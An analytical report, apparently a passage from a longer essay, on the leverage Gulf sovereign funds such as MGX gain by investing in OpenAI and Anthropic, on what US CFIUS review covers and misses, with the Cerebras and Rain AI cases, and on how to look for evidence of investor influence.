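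At the lower price, $10 billion would buy 0.79% of OpenAI instead of 0.70%, a difference worth about $1.1 billion. The other investors got the same discount, so it wasn't a favor to Abu Dhabi.

As the round shrank, the Emirati group became more important to it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Has $11 Billion Secured* (2026) reported on October 31 that investors from the UAE would probably anchor the round, making a large early commitment that would help bring in others. A week later, the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方，软银和Coatue拟各投资数亿美元* relayed a report that the group, including MGX, had committed billions of dollars and would probably be the largest investor. SoftBank and the American investment firm Coatue were each discussing investments of only hundreds of millions.

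OpenAI had closed on a first $11 billion by November 6. Two investors confirmed that MGX and SoftBank took part, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). The Emirati group's exact amount is not public, but a few possibilities show how different its importance looks depending on the measure:

| If the Emirati group invested | Share of the first $11bn | Share of a full $20bn round | Share of OpenAI |
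|---|---|---|---|
| $3bn | 27% | 15% | 0.2% |
| $5bn | 45% | 25% | 0.4% |
| $8bn | 73% | 40% | 0.6% |

In early December OpenAI was still looking for the other $9 billion and had given investors more time to commit. One financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of their wealthy clients wanted to take part, and described "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*). OpenAI has also moved its stock market listing to the first half of 2027.

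The known terms cover only the size and price of the round. No report describes the Emirati group getting votes, a board seat, a veto or extra information. But the group didn't need any of these to have leverage that autumn, because OpenAI was still trying to complete the first part of the round when it signed its four agreements with Abu Dhabi's government and companies on November 2.

### How much OpenAI needed the money

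OpenAI was not about to run out of cash. *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, says the company held more than $100 billion at the end of September. That is ten times the most the Emirati funds had discussed investing.

But OpenAI's spending had risen sharply. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) put its expected cash burn, the amount by which spending exceeds income, at $45 billion for 2026 and $40 billion for 2027. The 2026 figure was about 80% above the company's earlier forecast. Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026) reported that a July presentation to investors projected $278 billion of negative free cash flow from 2026 to 2030.

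These figures give a rough idea of how long the cash would last:

- OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If it spreads the rest of the year's $45 billion evenly, it will burn about $14 billion in the last quarter and start 2027 with $86 billion.
- After burning $40 billion in 2027, it would have $46 billion left.
- The July projection leaves $193 billion for 2028 to 2030, or about $64 billion a year. At that rate the money would run out around September 2028.

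A full $20 billion would delay that date by less than four months, and $10 billion from Abu Dhabi by less than two. The estimate is crude, partly because the July projection predates the latest increase in spending. Still, the estimate would have to be very wrong for the Emirati money to be urgent in 2026.

OpenAI most likely pressed investors because it needed a successful round more than it needed the cash. It had estimated that its computing agreements would cost about $750 billion through 2030, so suppliers have to believe that it can keep raising money. Dina noted that OpenAI has no rating from the major credit agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. A round that fell far short of its target months before a listing could worry both lenders and suppliers. By anchoring the round, the Emirati group helped OpenAI avoid that, which was probably worth more than two months of spending.

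OpenAI has bigger backers than MGX. Amazon committed $50 billion in February 2026, and Nvidia and SoftBank committed $30 billion each, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). Any of them could outspend MGX, but by November SoftBank was discussing only a tiny fraction of its earlier amount. Past investments are a poor guide to who will pay next time, so MGX's leverage is better judged by how many investors are ready to sign now.

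### After a listing, the threat to sell

Anthropic no longer depends on a few private investors. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the company expected to keep about $117 billion from its November listing and the accompanying private sale to seven technology companies. With the $131 billion it had when it filed in October, that makes about $248 billion, minus anything it has spent since then. The highest estimate of what MGX paid Anthropic in total before the listing is $5.4 billion, about 2% of that amount.

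The listing improved Anthropic's finances by slightly less than the headline figure. Google and AMD had already promised to provide $12.5 billion of what they paid as later financing, so that part of their purchases only brought the money forward. But $117 billion easily covers the $70.7 billion of commitments that fall due in the year after September 30. The company also had positive cash flow of $2.6 billion in the third quarter, 杨 reported. If MGX refused to invest again, it would make very little difference to Anthropic.

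MGX could threaten to sell instead. Its probable holding equals more than a fifth of the shares Anthropic sold to the public in November. A sudden sale could push down the share price, but it would take no cash out of the company.

A lower share price would hurt Anthropic mainly if it was about to sell more shares. If MGX's selling cut a $1.4 trillion valuation by 10% just before Anthropic raised $20 billion, Anthropic would have to issue about 11% more shares to get the same money, which would cost other shareholders about $2 billion. MGX would lose money too. If it sold $23 billion of stock at an average of 5% below the market price, it would lose more than $1.1 billion and have no shares left to threaten to sell. It also might not be able to sell yet. Shareholders from before a listing usually agree not to sell for several months, often 180 days, and a 180-day restriction would last until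 May 2027.

The threat to sell is therefore much weaker than the threat to stay out of a struggling private round. But a listing doesn't permanently remove the threat to withhold funding. Zinner puts Anthropic's long-term commitments at about $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. If share prices collapsed and the company could no longer sell stock to the public at a tolerable price, it might go back to a handful of rich funds and find them harder to bargain with.

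SpaceX is also hard to pressure this way, since its June listing raised 25 times what Humain had put into xAI. OpenAI is more exposed because it has to fill its current round and then find buyers for a listing. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI may have to list below $1.25 trillion unless investor sentiment improves. An anchor investor could be as valuable at the listing as one was in November.

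### What weakens the fund's hand

MGX would damage its own investment if it undermined OpenAI's round. If it owns 1% of OpenAI, its stake is worth about $12.5 billion at the latest valuation, and a 20% fall would cost it $2.5 billion. The potential loss is a good reason to doubt a threat to undermine the round if it comes from a fund that owns nothing else in the industry.

However, MGX also owns stakes in OpenAI's rivals. If trouble at OpenAI sent customers to Anthropic and raised Anthropic's shares by 10%, MGX's stake there of about $25 billion would gain $2.5 billion, roughly offsetting its loss on OpenAI. But a failed round at OpenAI might frighten investors away from the whole industry, and MGX would then lose on both stakes. This seems at least as likely, because the two companies' expected valuations fell together in the autumn of 2026. Owning stakes in several labs gives MGX other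 places to invest, but it wouldn't reduce MGX's losses in a general panic.

Fear of missing a later round can also restrain an investor. A popular private lab chooses who gets shares and can leave out a fund that made unwelcome demands. That risk was serious when OpenAI had more offers than shares to sell, but in December 2026 OpenAI was giving investors extra time to accept. A listing removes this risk too, because the fund can buy shares on the stock exchange without asking the lab.

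The other restraint is cash. Funding the whole Emirati contribution by itself could have used up a year of MGX's planned spending, which may be why it put together a syndicate. Dina described MGX's latest fund as the first for which Abu Dhabi relied on outside investors. The emirate might have had less cash to spare, but it could equally be that MGX wanted to make bigger investments and share the risk. Given the size of its sovereign funds, Abu Dhabi is unlikely to be short of money for one funding round.

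Cash may be tighter elsewhere in the Gulf. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund reported holding $19.4 billion of American-listed shares at the end of September 2025, down from $23.8 billion three months earlier. A fund can sell shares because it needs money or prefers other investments, and the filing does not give the reason. Gulf governments also have to pay for repairs and additional air defense because of the war that reached the region in March 2026.

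A shortage of money would reduce a fund's leverage over a lab, because that leverage depends on the lab's hope of further investment. If executives think a fund can't afford the next round, they have little reason to please it. The fund might even have to sell its shares, whatever the lab does.

### Limits on dependence, and what they cost

A lab could cap how much of any round comes from funds that one government controls. The cap would have to count MGX, Mubadala and any Emirati partners together, or a syndicate could get around it. It should also count money that MGX manages for outsiders, since MGX decides whether to invest it.

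Suppose OpenAI had set the cap at 15%, and the Emirati group supplied $5 billion of the first $11 billion. With $6 billion from other investors, the cap would have limited the group to about $1.1 billion. OpenAI would have closed on $7.1 billion, $3.9 billion less than without the cap.

A cap costs a lab the most funding when other investors are scarce, which is also when a single fund has the most leverage. Executives would then be tempted to waive the cap. The OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could make that harder by requiring its own approval for exceptions. Publishing each exception would let outsiders judge the reasons for it.

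A cash reserve lets a lab wait for better offers. A reserve covering one year of OpenAI's expected burn would be about $40 billion. If the cash earns 4% while shareholders expect a 15% return, holding it costs them the equivalent of $4.4 billion a year. The lab must also keep the reserve separate from money it already plans to spend, such as on next year's chips. OpenAI had over $100 billion in the bank and still felt pressure to fill its round, because it had already planned to spend far more than that.

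A broad investor base makes each fund easier to replace, but it takes longer to assemble, and the lab has to share its finances with more people. OpenAI's secrecy about its finances was one reason investors stayed away. Small investors can also lose interest at the same time. Individuals put more than $3 billion into OpenAI's March round, but eight months later an adviser to wealthy clients couldn't find a single interested client.

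A lab that replaced Gulf funds with suppliers such as Amazon and Nvidia would raise larger sums, but it would risk depending on the same company for both money and computing. Borrowing would let a lab avoid selling shares, but it would have to pay interest even in a bad year. For OpenAI, getting a credit rating would be a sensible first step if the rating were good enough to lower its borrowing costs.

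A lab could also refuse to sign contracts with an investor's government while that investor is deciding whether to join a round. This would delay deals and might lose the lab a customer. OpenAI's round was still open on December 2, so this rule would have delayed its Abu Dhabi agreements by at least a month.

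## What government review checks and what it misses

Executives who need an investor's money may be tempted to waive the limits they have set for that investor. The US government, mainly through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), can impose limits that executives cannot waive. This group of federal departments, chaired by the Treasury secretary, reviews foreign investments for national security risks.

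CFIUS can't review every purchase by a foreign state. Whether it can review a small stake depends on the rights that come with the shares, not on their value.

### Which stakes CFIUS can review

CFIUS can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American company. The regulations define control as the power to decide important matters and set no minimum percentage, but they exclude purely passive purchases of 10% or less of the votes. Ordinary protections for minority shareholders, such as the power to veto changes to the rights of their own class of shares, don't count as control either.

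Since 2020, CFIUS has also been able to review some stakes that fall short of control, but only in sensitive businesses. These are companies that develop critical technologies, perform certain functions for critical infrastructure, or hold sensitive personal data about US citizens, according to the legal reference site FindLaw. A minority stake in such a company becomes a "covered investment" if it gives the investor any one of three things, which FindLaw's *Covered investment* sets out:

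- access to material non-public technical information
- a board seat, an observer's seat or the right to nominate a director
- involvement, other than by voting shares, in key decisions about the company's critical technologies, infrastructure or sensitive data

OpenAI and Anthropic probably count as sensitive businesses because of their data. For example, the rules cover health information about more than a million people, and many people tell chatbots about their illnesses. It is less clear that a frontier model is a critical technology. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Critical technologies* mainly covers weapons and items under export control. The diffusion framework that Trump rescinded would have put the weights of the most powerful closed models under export control. SpaceX is an easier case because its rockets are export-controlled. The Gulf funds that bought into xAI now own shares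 in SpaceX.

This uncertainty affects how well the first test protects a lab's secrets. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Material nonpublic technical information*, a definition from a 2018 pilot program, covers information needed to develop or produce a critical technology. It excludes information about a company's financial performance, and the current rules are much the same. A fund can therefore read a lab's accounts without becoming subject to review. If the lab's training methods are not a critical technology, the fund could arguably learn those too.

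### When the parties must file

Most filings are voluntary. A filing is mandatory if the deal meets either of two tests, and the parties must then submit it at least 30 days before closing, according to the eCFR's *Mandatory declarations*. If they don't, they risk a fine of up to $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater.

The first test is for foreign governments. eCFR's *Substantial interest* requires that the investor acquire at least 25% of the votes in a sensitive business and that a single foreign state hold at least 49% of the votes in the investor. When the state owns the investor through another company, that company counts as owning all of the investor if it holds a majority. For example, if a state owns 75% of company B, and B owns 51% of investor A, the state's interest in A is 75%. If B owned only 49% of A, the state's interest would be 75% of 49%, or 36.75%,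 which is too low for the test to apply.

For a fund run by a general partner, only the state's share of that general partner counts. For MGX's first fund, that means the state's share of the MGX company that manages it, regardless of how much of the fund's $49 billion came from governments. MGX has not published how Mubadala and G42 divide its ownership, but if Mubadala has more than half, the rules treat MGX as entirely state-owned.

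No Gulf fund is close to the 25% threshold at a frontier lab. To get 25% of Anthropic's general vote, a fund would need just over half of the company's Class A shares, worth about $460 billion at the first-day closing price. That is more than nine times the size of MGX's first fund. At SpaceX, nobody else can reach 25% while Musk has about 84% of the votes.

The second test applies to an investment of any size if the investor gets control or one of the three rights, and the company makes a critical technology that would need an American license for export to the investor's country. Common encryption products are mostly exempt. CFIUS also gives lighter treatment to qualifying investors from a list of countries that has consisted of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

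Here is how two stakes in a lab would fare, assuming that the lab is a sensitive business and the buyer is an Abu Dhabi state fund:

| Question | 2% passive stake | 2% stake with a board observer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the fund get control? | No | No |
| Does it get one of the three rights? | No | Yes, the observer's seat |
| Can CFIUS review the deal? | No | Yes |
| Does the deal reach the 25% threshold? | No | No |
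| Must the parties file? | No | Only if the lab's technology needs an export license for the UAE |

eCFR gives a similar example, in which an investor buys 4% of a company that makes a critical technology and gets the right to observe its board meetings. CFIUS could review that deal. At SpaceX, an observer's seat for MGX would almost certainly require a filing. At OpenAI or Anthropic, the answer depends on whether anything the lab makes needs an export license.

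MGX can therefore own about $25 billion of Anthropic without a review, while a $10 million stake that comes with a board observer could be reviewed. The Mubadala company that bought Anthropic shares from FTX was probably also outside CFIUS's jurisdiction, because the shares came with no voting rights and no known special rights.

A state that invests through someone else's fund can fall outside the rules. In one eCFR example, an outside investor sits on a fund's advisory board but gets no technical information, board rights or say in the company's decisions, so its indirect stake is not a covered investment. But if a passive investor later gets an observer's seat, that new right can bring its stake under review.

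### What CFIUS can demand

The parties can submit a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses within 30 days, or a full notice, which normally takes up to 90 days of review and investigation. CFIUS can then clear the deal or ask for changes. The statute lets it "negotiate, enter into or impose, and enforce any agreement or condition" to reduce a security risk (quoted in Schwartz 2025, *Thicker Than Artificial Intelligence*).

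CFIUS could require the fund to give up its observer's seat at a lab, bar the fund's staff from research systems, or make the lab pay for outside audits. If no conditions would be enough, only the president can block the deal or order the investor to sell. Courts cannot overrule the president's judgment of the security risk, but they can require a fair procedure. CFIUS can also review a deal that closed years ago if it never cleared the deal.

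The law requires CFIUS to keep filings confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether MGX has filed over OpenAI, xAI or Anthropic. The lack of a public case doesn't show that there was no review. Two reviews of Gulf investments in AI chip companies did become public, one because the company wanted to list its shares and the other because of a leak.

### Cerebras and G42

Cerebras, a California company that makes unusually large AI chips, got 83% of its revenue from G42 in 2023 (about $65 million of $79 million) and 87% in the first half of 2024 (about $119 million of $136 million). The company reported these figures in *Risk Factors* (2024), part of its first filing for a stock market listing.

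G42 was also an investor in Cerebras. It had paid $40 million for about 1% of the company in 2021 and had agreed to buy another $335 million of shares by April 2025, with an option to buy more at a 17.5% discount, according to EnterpriseAM's *G42 cleared to buy non-voting shares in chipmaker Cerebras*. Edwards (2024), in *Cerebras Likely to Delay Plans of Going Public*, put the resulting stake at more than 5%.

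Cerebras and G42 voluntarily notified CFIUS of G42's planned share purchase. They later changed the deal to give G42 non-voting shares, argued that CFIUS had no power over such a purchase, and asked in September 2024 to withdraw their notice, according to AGBI's *Cerebras IPO still in limbo over US fears on Abu Dhabi stake* (2025). CFIUS was still considering that request in March 2025. By then, Cerebras had postponed a listing planned for mid-October 2024.

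Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025) reported Cerebras's March 31, 2025 announcement that it had resolved "all open issues" with CFIUS. CFIUS did not comment, according to a CNBC story carried by NBC Miami, so there may have been conditions that neither side disclosed.

Voting isn't one of the three rights that make a small stake reviewable, so giving up votes doesn't by itself put a stake beyond review. It is more likely to help the investor avoid a finding of control. A customer that supplies 87% of a company's revenue may already be able to decide some of the company's important matters, and votes would have added to that power. That may be why the companies made the shares nonvoting, though neither has confirmed it.

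G42 gave up its votes in the new shares to get clearance, and the review caused about five and a half months of delay. It did not make Cerebras less dependent on G42, even though G42 could have done far more damage by canceling orders than by voting 5% of the stock.

Even if the government had blocked G42's purchase of Cerebras shares, the financial relationship might not have ended. The two companies had agreed that, in that case, they would try to find an "economic solution" that gave G42 the same payments it would have received as a shareholder. A lab and a fund could write a similar clause. Cerebras also warned investors that its non-voting shares could convert into voting ones, so an investor holding them might give up votes to get through a review and regain them later.

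G42's investment after the review is harder to trace. Cerebras withdrew its first IPO registration in October 2025, days after raising $1.1 billion at a valuation of $8.1 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Computing, Chip Startup Cerebras Withdraws IPO Registration* (2025). That December, Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025) reported that Cerebras no longer listed G42 as an investor, although G42 was still its biggest customer. But when Cerebras went public in May 2026, Circuit's *Cerebras raises $5.5B ahead of Nasdaq debut in landmark IPO* reported that G42 stood to gain from its 2021 stake. These reports conflict unless Cerebras's list left out small shareholders.

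If G42 gave up its planned $335 million purchase of 22.9 million Cerebras shares to get clearance, it lost a stake that would have been worth about $4.2 billion at the listing price of $185, assuming Cerebras did not split its stock in between. The shares then rose about 70% on their first day. Fortune's *Cerebras soars almost 70% by market close in a true blockbuster IPO* (2026) observed that the old worries about G42 seemed far behind the company by then. Cerebras (2026) had also signed up OpenAI as a customer and reported $510 million of revenue for 2025. An order from another large customer can reduce an investor's leverage in a way that the change to non-voting shares could not.

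### Rain AI and Prosperity7

Prosperity7, a $1 billion venture fund owned by the Saudi state oil company, Aramco, could not get clearance on any terms for its investment in Rain AI, a Silicon Valley startup designing chips inspired by the brain. The fund had helped lead Rain's $25 million funding round in 2022. Altman had also invested in Rain.

CFIUS reviewed the deal after the fact and told Prosperity7 to unwind it, according to Bloomberg News' *US Compels Saudi Fund to Exit AI Chip Startup Backed by Altman* (2023). The fund sold its shares to Grep VC, another Silicon Valley investor. Bloomberg's claim that CFIUS forced the sale comes from unnamed sources. Altman, Rain and both investors did not respond to Bloomberg, and CFIUS said it could not discuss specific transactions. The sale itself is better documented than the reason for it, because PitchBook, a data company, identified the buyer.

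Rain's whole funding round was tiny compared with OpenAI's latest one. A fund can't assume that a small or early investment is safe from government review, or that review can't follow once a deal has closed. The order made Rain lose a lead investor after it had accepted the money, although the startup could keep the money because Prosperity7 sold its shares to someone else.

Both cases involved chips and investors with links to China. G42 had worked with Huawei, and Aramco had invested billions of dollars in China's energy industry. Schwartz notes that Prosperity7 later became the only foreign investor in the Chinese AI company Zhipu, in 2024. CFIUS did not publish its reasons in either case, but the reporting suggests that officials worried mainly about American technology reaching China. That worry, which G42 could ease by cutting ties with Huawei, is different from the worry that Abu Dhabi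 or Riyadh might influence an American company for its own purposes.

### The fast track for known investors

President Trump's America First Investment Policy, issued in February 2025, made distance from China even more important. It promised faster reviews for investors from allied and partner countries that "avoid partnering with United States foreign adversaries" (quoted in HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program*, 2026). It also welcomed passive investment from all foreigners and called for conditions that companies can complete within a fixed time, instead of open-ended compliance duties. Fixed time limits could weaken safeguards at a lab, where a fund's access to secrets would need monitoring for as long as the fund kept an observer's seat.

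The Treasury announced the resulting Known Investor Program in May 2025. Investors give CFIUS detailed information about themselves in advance, so officials have less to check when a deal arrives. CFIUS has tested the idea on a sample of its most frequent filers but has not named them. In February 2026 the Treasury published 15 proposed entry requirements and asked for comments by March 18. In *Public Comments Closing Soon on Known Investor Program*, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs said it expected a final notice later in the year.

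No requirement formally excludes the Gulf states. Cleary Trade Watch's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) lists all 15, and several give a fair idea of how a Gulf fund would do:

| Proposed requirement | How a Gulf fund might fare |
|---|---|
| Filings on three separate deals in the past three years, at least one of them concluded, and another expected within 12 months | Plausible for a fund that buys whole companies; impossible for one that takes only passive stakes |
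| Headquarters outside China and the other adversary countries | MGX, Mubadala and the Saudi and Qatari funds pass |
| No more than 10% ownership by an adversary government or a blacklisted company | Wholly state-owned Gulf funds pass |
| No director or officer who lives in, or is a citizen of, an adversary country | Depends on each fund's staff |
| No known parts from certain blacklisted suppliers in products or services sold to others | Hardest for a technology company such as G42, which says it has phased out Chinese hardware |

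Mubadala and MGX could probably qualify on these terms if they have filed often enough. The law firm Pillsbury expects the main beneficiaries to be frequent filers from countries that CFIUS considers low-risk, so officials would still have some discretion. They might ask, for example, about Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala and is the UAE's envoy to China. His role as envoy breaks none of the requirements in the table, but applicants must also show "verifiable distance" from adversary countries.

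Qualifying for the Known Investor Program would save a fund time but would not exempt it from review. Mondaq's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* explains that the program does not change CFIUS's jurisdiction or replace formal filings. The program would help little with buying a passive 2% of a lab, because CFIUS does not review such a purchase. It would be more useful to MGX for purchases like Aligned Data Centers, where MGX shares ownership of the whole company.

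### What the review leaves out

Human rights have no clear place in a CFIUS review. For deals by foreign governments, the statute directs officials to consider factors such as the country's nuclear proliferation record and its cooperation against terrorism, but it doesn't mention how the government treats its own citizens. CFIUS could treat the ToTok allegations as a warning about what G42 might do with Americans' data, but the mass trial of Emirati dissidents would be hard to call a threat to American security. Anthropic had more freedom when it excluded Saudi buyers from the FTX sale, because a company can turn down a shareholder for any lawful reason.

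The three tests cover board seats, technical information and formal roles in decisions, so they also miss the influence a fund has because it might be a major investor in a lab's next funding round. CFIUS doesn't normally review sales contracts either, such as G42's agreement to distribute OpenAI's models. The Commerce Department controls exports of chips and some technology, but it doesn't check whether a lab has softened a chatbot's answers about a monarchy to please a shareholder.

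There is a reasonable case for keeping CFIUS's authority narrow. Nearly every large investor has some soft power, so a committee that could block deals over it would have few limits on its discretion. An administration could use that discretion to punish a lab that criticized it or to favor a friendly investor. Clear tests also let a lab design a passive stake and know in advance that it is lawful.

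The tests for whether an investor is passive are based on the rights it holds, so they work badly when its influence comes from something else. Cerebras is the clearest example. Requiring labs to disclose foreign-state investors would address this with less risk of abuse than giving CFIUS more power to block deals, because the public could judge the relationship without officials having to approve it.

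### World Liberty Financial

The president makes the final decision on deals that CFIUS wants to block. President Trump's family has done business with MGX and, according to The Wall Street Journal, with its chairman. It did so through World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company it founded in 2024 with the family of Steve Witkoff, who became Trump's Middle East envoy.

MGX announced in March 2025 that it would invest $2 billion in Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. On May 1, Zach Witkoff, the envoy's son and a co-founder of World Liberty, told a conference in Dubai that MGX would pay with USD1, the company's stablecoin. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, in this case one dollar. The issuer holds the dollars buyers pay and earns interest on them. At 4% interest, $2 billion would earn about $80 million a year for as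 long as nobody redeemed the tokens. The payment also gave the new stablecoin a large and prestigious first user.

Two weeks later, Trump visited Abu Dhabi and the two governments announced the 5 GW AI campus. The New York Times investigated both deals in September 2025 and reported no evidence that either side had explicitly offered one deal in return for the other. Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, told CNBC that MGX had chosen the currency without Binance's involvement.

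The Wall Street Journal reported a more direct connection at the end of January 2026: a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed, four days before Trump's inauguration, to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. The buyers paid half at once, and $187 million of that went to Trump family entities. The newspaper also reported that the deal gave board seats to two G42 executives. If this is correct, Tahnoon, who chairs both MGX and G42, became a business partner of Trump's family just before Trump took charge of the government that reviews both companies' deals.

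The White House denied any conflict of interest. It said Trump's children manage his assets in a trust and the president has no involvement in business deals that would affect his official duties. Trump told reporters that he didn't know about the investment and that his sons handled the business. World Liberty said that neither Trump nor Steve Witkoff took part in the deal, and that the deal gave nobody access to government decisions or influence over policy. The company also objected to being held to a standard that other private companies don't face when they raise money.

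These replies address whether Trump negotiated the deal, but he could have a conflict of interest even if he did not. An official who knows that an investor has paid his family has a reason to favor the investor, even without a promise or a conversation. A criminal conflict-of-interest law would require most federal officials to stay out of such a decision, but it does not apply to the president.

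There is less evidence that the conflict changed a review. CFIUS settled the Cerebras case ten weeks after the inauguration, but G42 had agreed in 2024 to take non-voting shares, and the new administration was already encouraging investment from allies. Trump approved the TikTok deal in September 2025, but MGX got a stake the same size as Oracle's and Silver Lake's, so the terms alone don't suggest special treatment. MGX's passive stakes in the labs needed no approval under any president. The conflict would matter most if a Gulf fund asked for more than a passive stake, such as an observer's seat on OpenAI's board, because CFIUS could then review the deal and Trump might have to decide it.

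### Congress

Members of Congress responded quickly to the Journal's report. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, opened an inquiry in February 2026 and asked World Liberty for records. As a member of the minority, he could not compel the company to hand them over. The same month, the Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to determine whether the Emirati stake called for a CFIUS review.

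The regulations fit the World Liberty stake better than they fit the labs' passive investors. A 49% stake with board seats would be a covered investment if World Liberty holds enough sensitive data about Americans, and it is well above the 25% threshold for a mandatory filing. But that threshold applies only if a foreign state owns at least 49% of the buyer, and it isn't clear whether Sheikh Tahnoon invested for the state or for himself. The president can also dismiss Bessent, who chairs CFIUS.

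These inquiries concerned a cryptocurrency company, not a frontier lab. The closest earlier request about an investor in what is now SpaceX came in October 2022, when Senator Chris Murphy asked CFIUS to examine the Saudi stake in Twitter. No public decision followed.

Federal law sets no general ceiling on how much of an AI lab a foreign state may own. Only Congress can extend CFIUS's jurisdiction to purely passive stakes, by changing the statute. A simpler bill could require labs to name every foreign-state investor with more than 1% of their shares and to disclose their contracts with those investors. MGX's probable stake in Anthropic would exceed 1%, but it is well below the current 5% threshold for listed companies. The rule could also reveal, for the first time, the size of MGX's stake in OpenAI.

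## Looking for evidence that influence has been used

Government review doesn't cover what a lab does for a passive shareholder after the investment. To find out whether Gulf funds have used their influence, outsiders have to study what the labs build, whom they sell to, what they lobby for and what they say in public.

### What would count as evidence

A change in a lab's conduct is good evidence of influence if it favors the investor's state, follows the investment or a serious prospect of one, and is hard to explain any other way. Most changes that might qualify fail the last test, because labs have reasons besides investment to please Gulf governments. These governments are large customers with plentiful energy supplies, and the White House wants American companies to do business with them.

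Nvidia and Microsoft don't depend on Gulf capital, yet in early 2025 Nvidia attacked the Biden administration's limits on chip exports, and Microsoft asked for looser treatment of countries that included the UAE. A lab that took the same position after selling shares to MGX may have done so to please Abu Dhabi, or because it wanted the same thing as the rest of the industry.

Timing proves little without such a comparison. A timeline by Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee shows that the Treasury announced a fast track for foreign investors less than a week after MGX's $2 billion deal with Binance and World Liberty Financial. But MGX had announced the Binance investment in March 2025, about eight weeks before the Treasury acted. The timeline also includes the May repeal of the chip export rule. Chip companies, experts and partner countries had all criticized that rule, according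 to ORF America's *Trump’s Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions*, so the repeal had plenty of support without MGX.

A state can also shape opinion without owning shares in a lab. *UAE Infiltrating America* (2024), a report by the Human Rights Foundation, a campaign group, describes the UAE as one of the most prominent donors to American think tanks. Research partly funded by Abu Dhabi could lead a lab's policy staff to view the emirate more favorably, without any involvement from MGX.

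### Why silence is difficult to interpret

A lab's silence about its investors' governments, which critics often point to, is weak evidence of influence because most companies seldom criticize foreign governments, whoever owns their shares.

An outsider can learn little from a lab's silence about a fund's government, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the outsider initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the fund has swayed the lab's public statements. Suppose also that a swayed lab has a 5% chance of criticizing the fund's government in any given year, while an independent lab has a 20% chance.

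| What the lab does that year | If swayed | If independent | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 95% | 80% | 12% |
| Criticizes the government | 5% | 20% | 3% |

A year of silence hardly changes the estimate, while one public criticism cuts it by more than two-thirds. Even if each year counted as separate evidence, five silent years would raise the estimate to only about 21%.

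A lab may also keep quiet to avoid offending the US government. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its October 2026 listing documents of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on AI safety. Criticizing chip sales to the UAE would mean criticizing President Trump's policy, so a lab that says nothing about them could be afraid of the government rather than deferring to MGX.

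A lab's silence about a government is stronger evidence of influence if the lab used to talk about that government and stopped after selling it shares, or if the lab still criticizes similar governments that own none of its shares.

### Anthropic before and after

Anthropic is the easiest lab to test because it published detailed policy positions both before and after it took Gulf money directly.

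| Date | Gulf money | Anthropic's public position |
|---|---|---|
| Apr 2025 | | Supports worldwide limits on chip exports |
| Jul 2025 | Memo about seeking it leaks | Wants the supply chain for frontier AI on American soil |
| Sept 2025 | Qatar invests | |
| Oct 2025 | | Warns against supplying American chips to China |
| Jan 2026 | | Amodei describes undemocratic countries with large data centers as a lesser danger than China |
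| Feb 2026 | MGX and Qatar invest | |
| May 2026 | MGX and Qatar invest again | Publishes a paper on keeping ahead of China |
| Sept 2026 | | Exposes an influence operation linked to Emirati officials |
| Nov 2026 | MGX buys in the listing | |

Anthropic's position on chip exports became narrower. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) "strongly supports" the Biden administration's worldwide caps on chip exports and asks the government to strengthen them. Its *2028* (May 2026) asks for action against chip smuggling and Chinese companies' use of data centers abroad, but doesn't ask for the worldwide caps to return. The change suits Abu Dhabi and came after Abu Dhabi had invested.

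But Trump had already scrapped the caps in May 2025, four months before Qatar invested and nine months before MGX did. A company lobbying in 2026 had good reason to focus on rules that might be adopted. Anthropic's older position was also less hostile to the Gulf than it looks. The company defended the caps as a way to stay ahead of China and stop smuggling, and made no comparable argument about Gulf politics. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a summary of the comment, proposed letting countries in the UAE's tier get more chips through agreements between governments if their data centers were secure. The UAE later got its chips in roughly this way.

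One request in the 2026 paper even goes against Abu Dhabi's commercial interest. Stopping Chinese companies from renting American chips abroad would take potential customers away from G42.

Amodei's language about the Gulf softened between his July 2025 memo, which called its rulers "dictators", and his January 2026 essay, and Qatar invested between the two. But the memo was private and the essay was written for publication, which is enough to explain the difference in tone. The essay also discussed undemocratic countries with data centers, just a month before MGX's first direct investment. A company anxious to please Abu Dhabi might have left that subject out.

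Anthropic's conduct on hardware has stayed the same. When the memo leaked, Anthropic spokesperson Christopher Nulty told WIRED that the company had "always believed" the supply chain for developing frontier models should be on American soil, according to *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments*. After three funding rounds with Gulf investors, Anthropic still hasn't announced a data center in the region.

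### The Intercept's charge

In June 2026 Biddle accused Anthropic in The Intercept of a double standard. The May paper argues that democracies must lead in AI and lists ways the Chinese Communist Party uses the technology for repression, such as censorship and the surveillance of minorities in Xinjiang. Biddle objected that it doesn't mention that Abu Dhabi, an authoritarian monarchy, owns part of the company.

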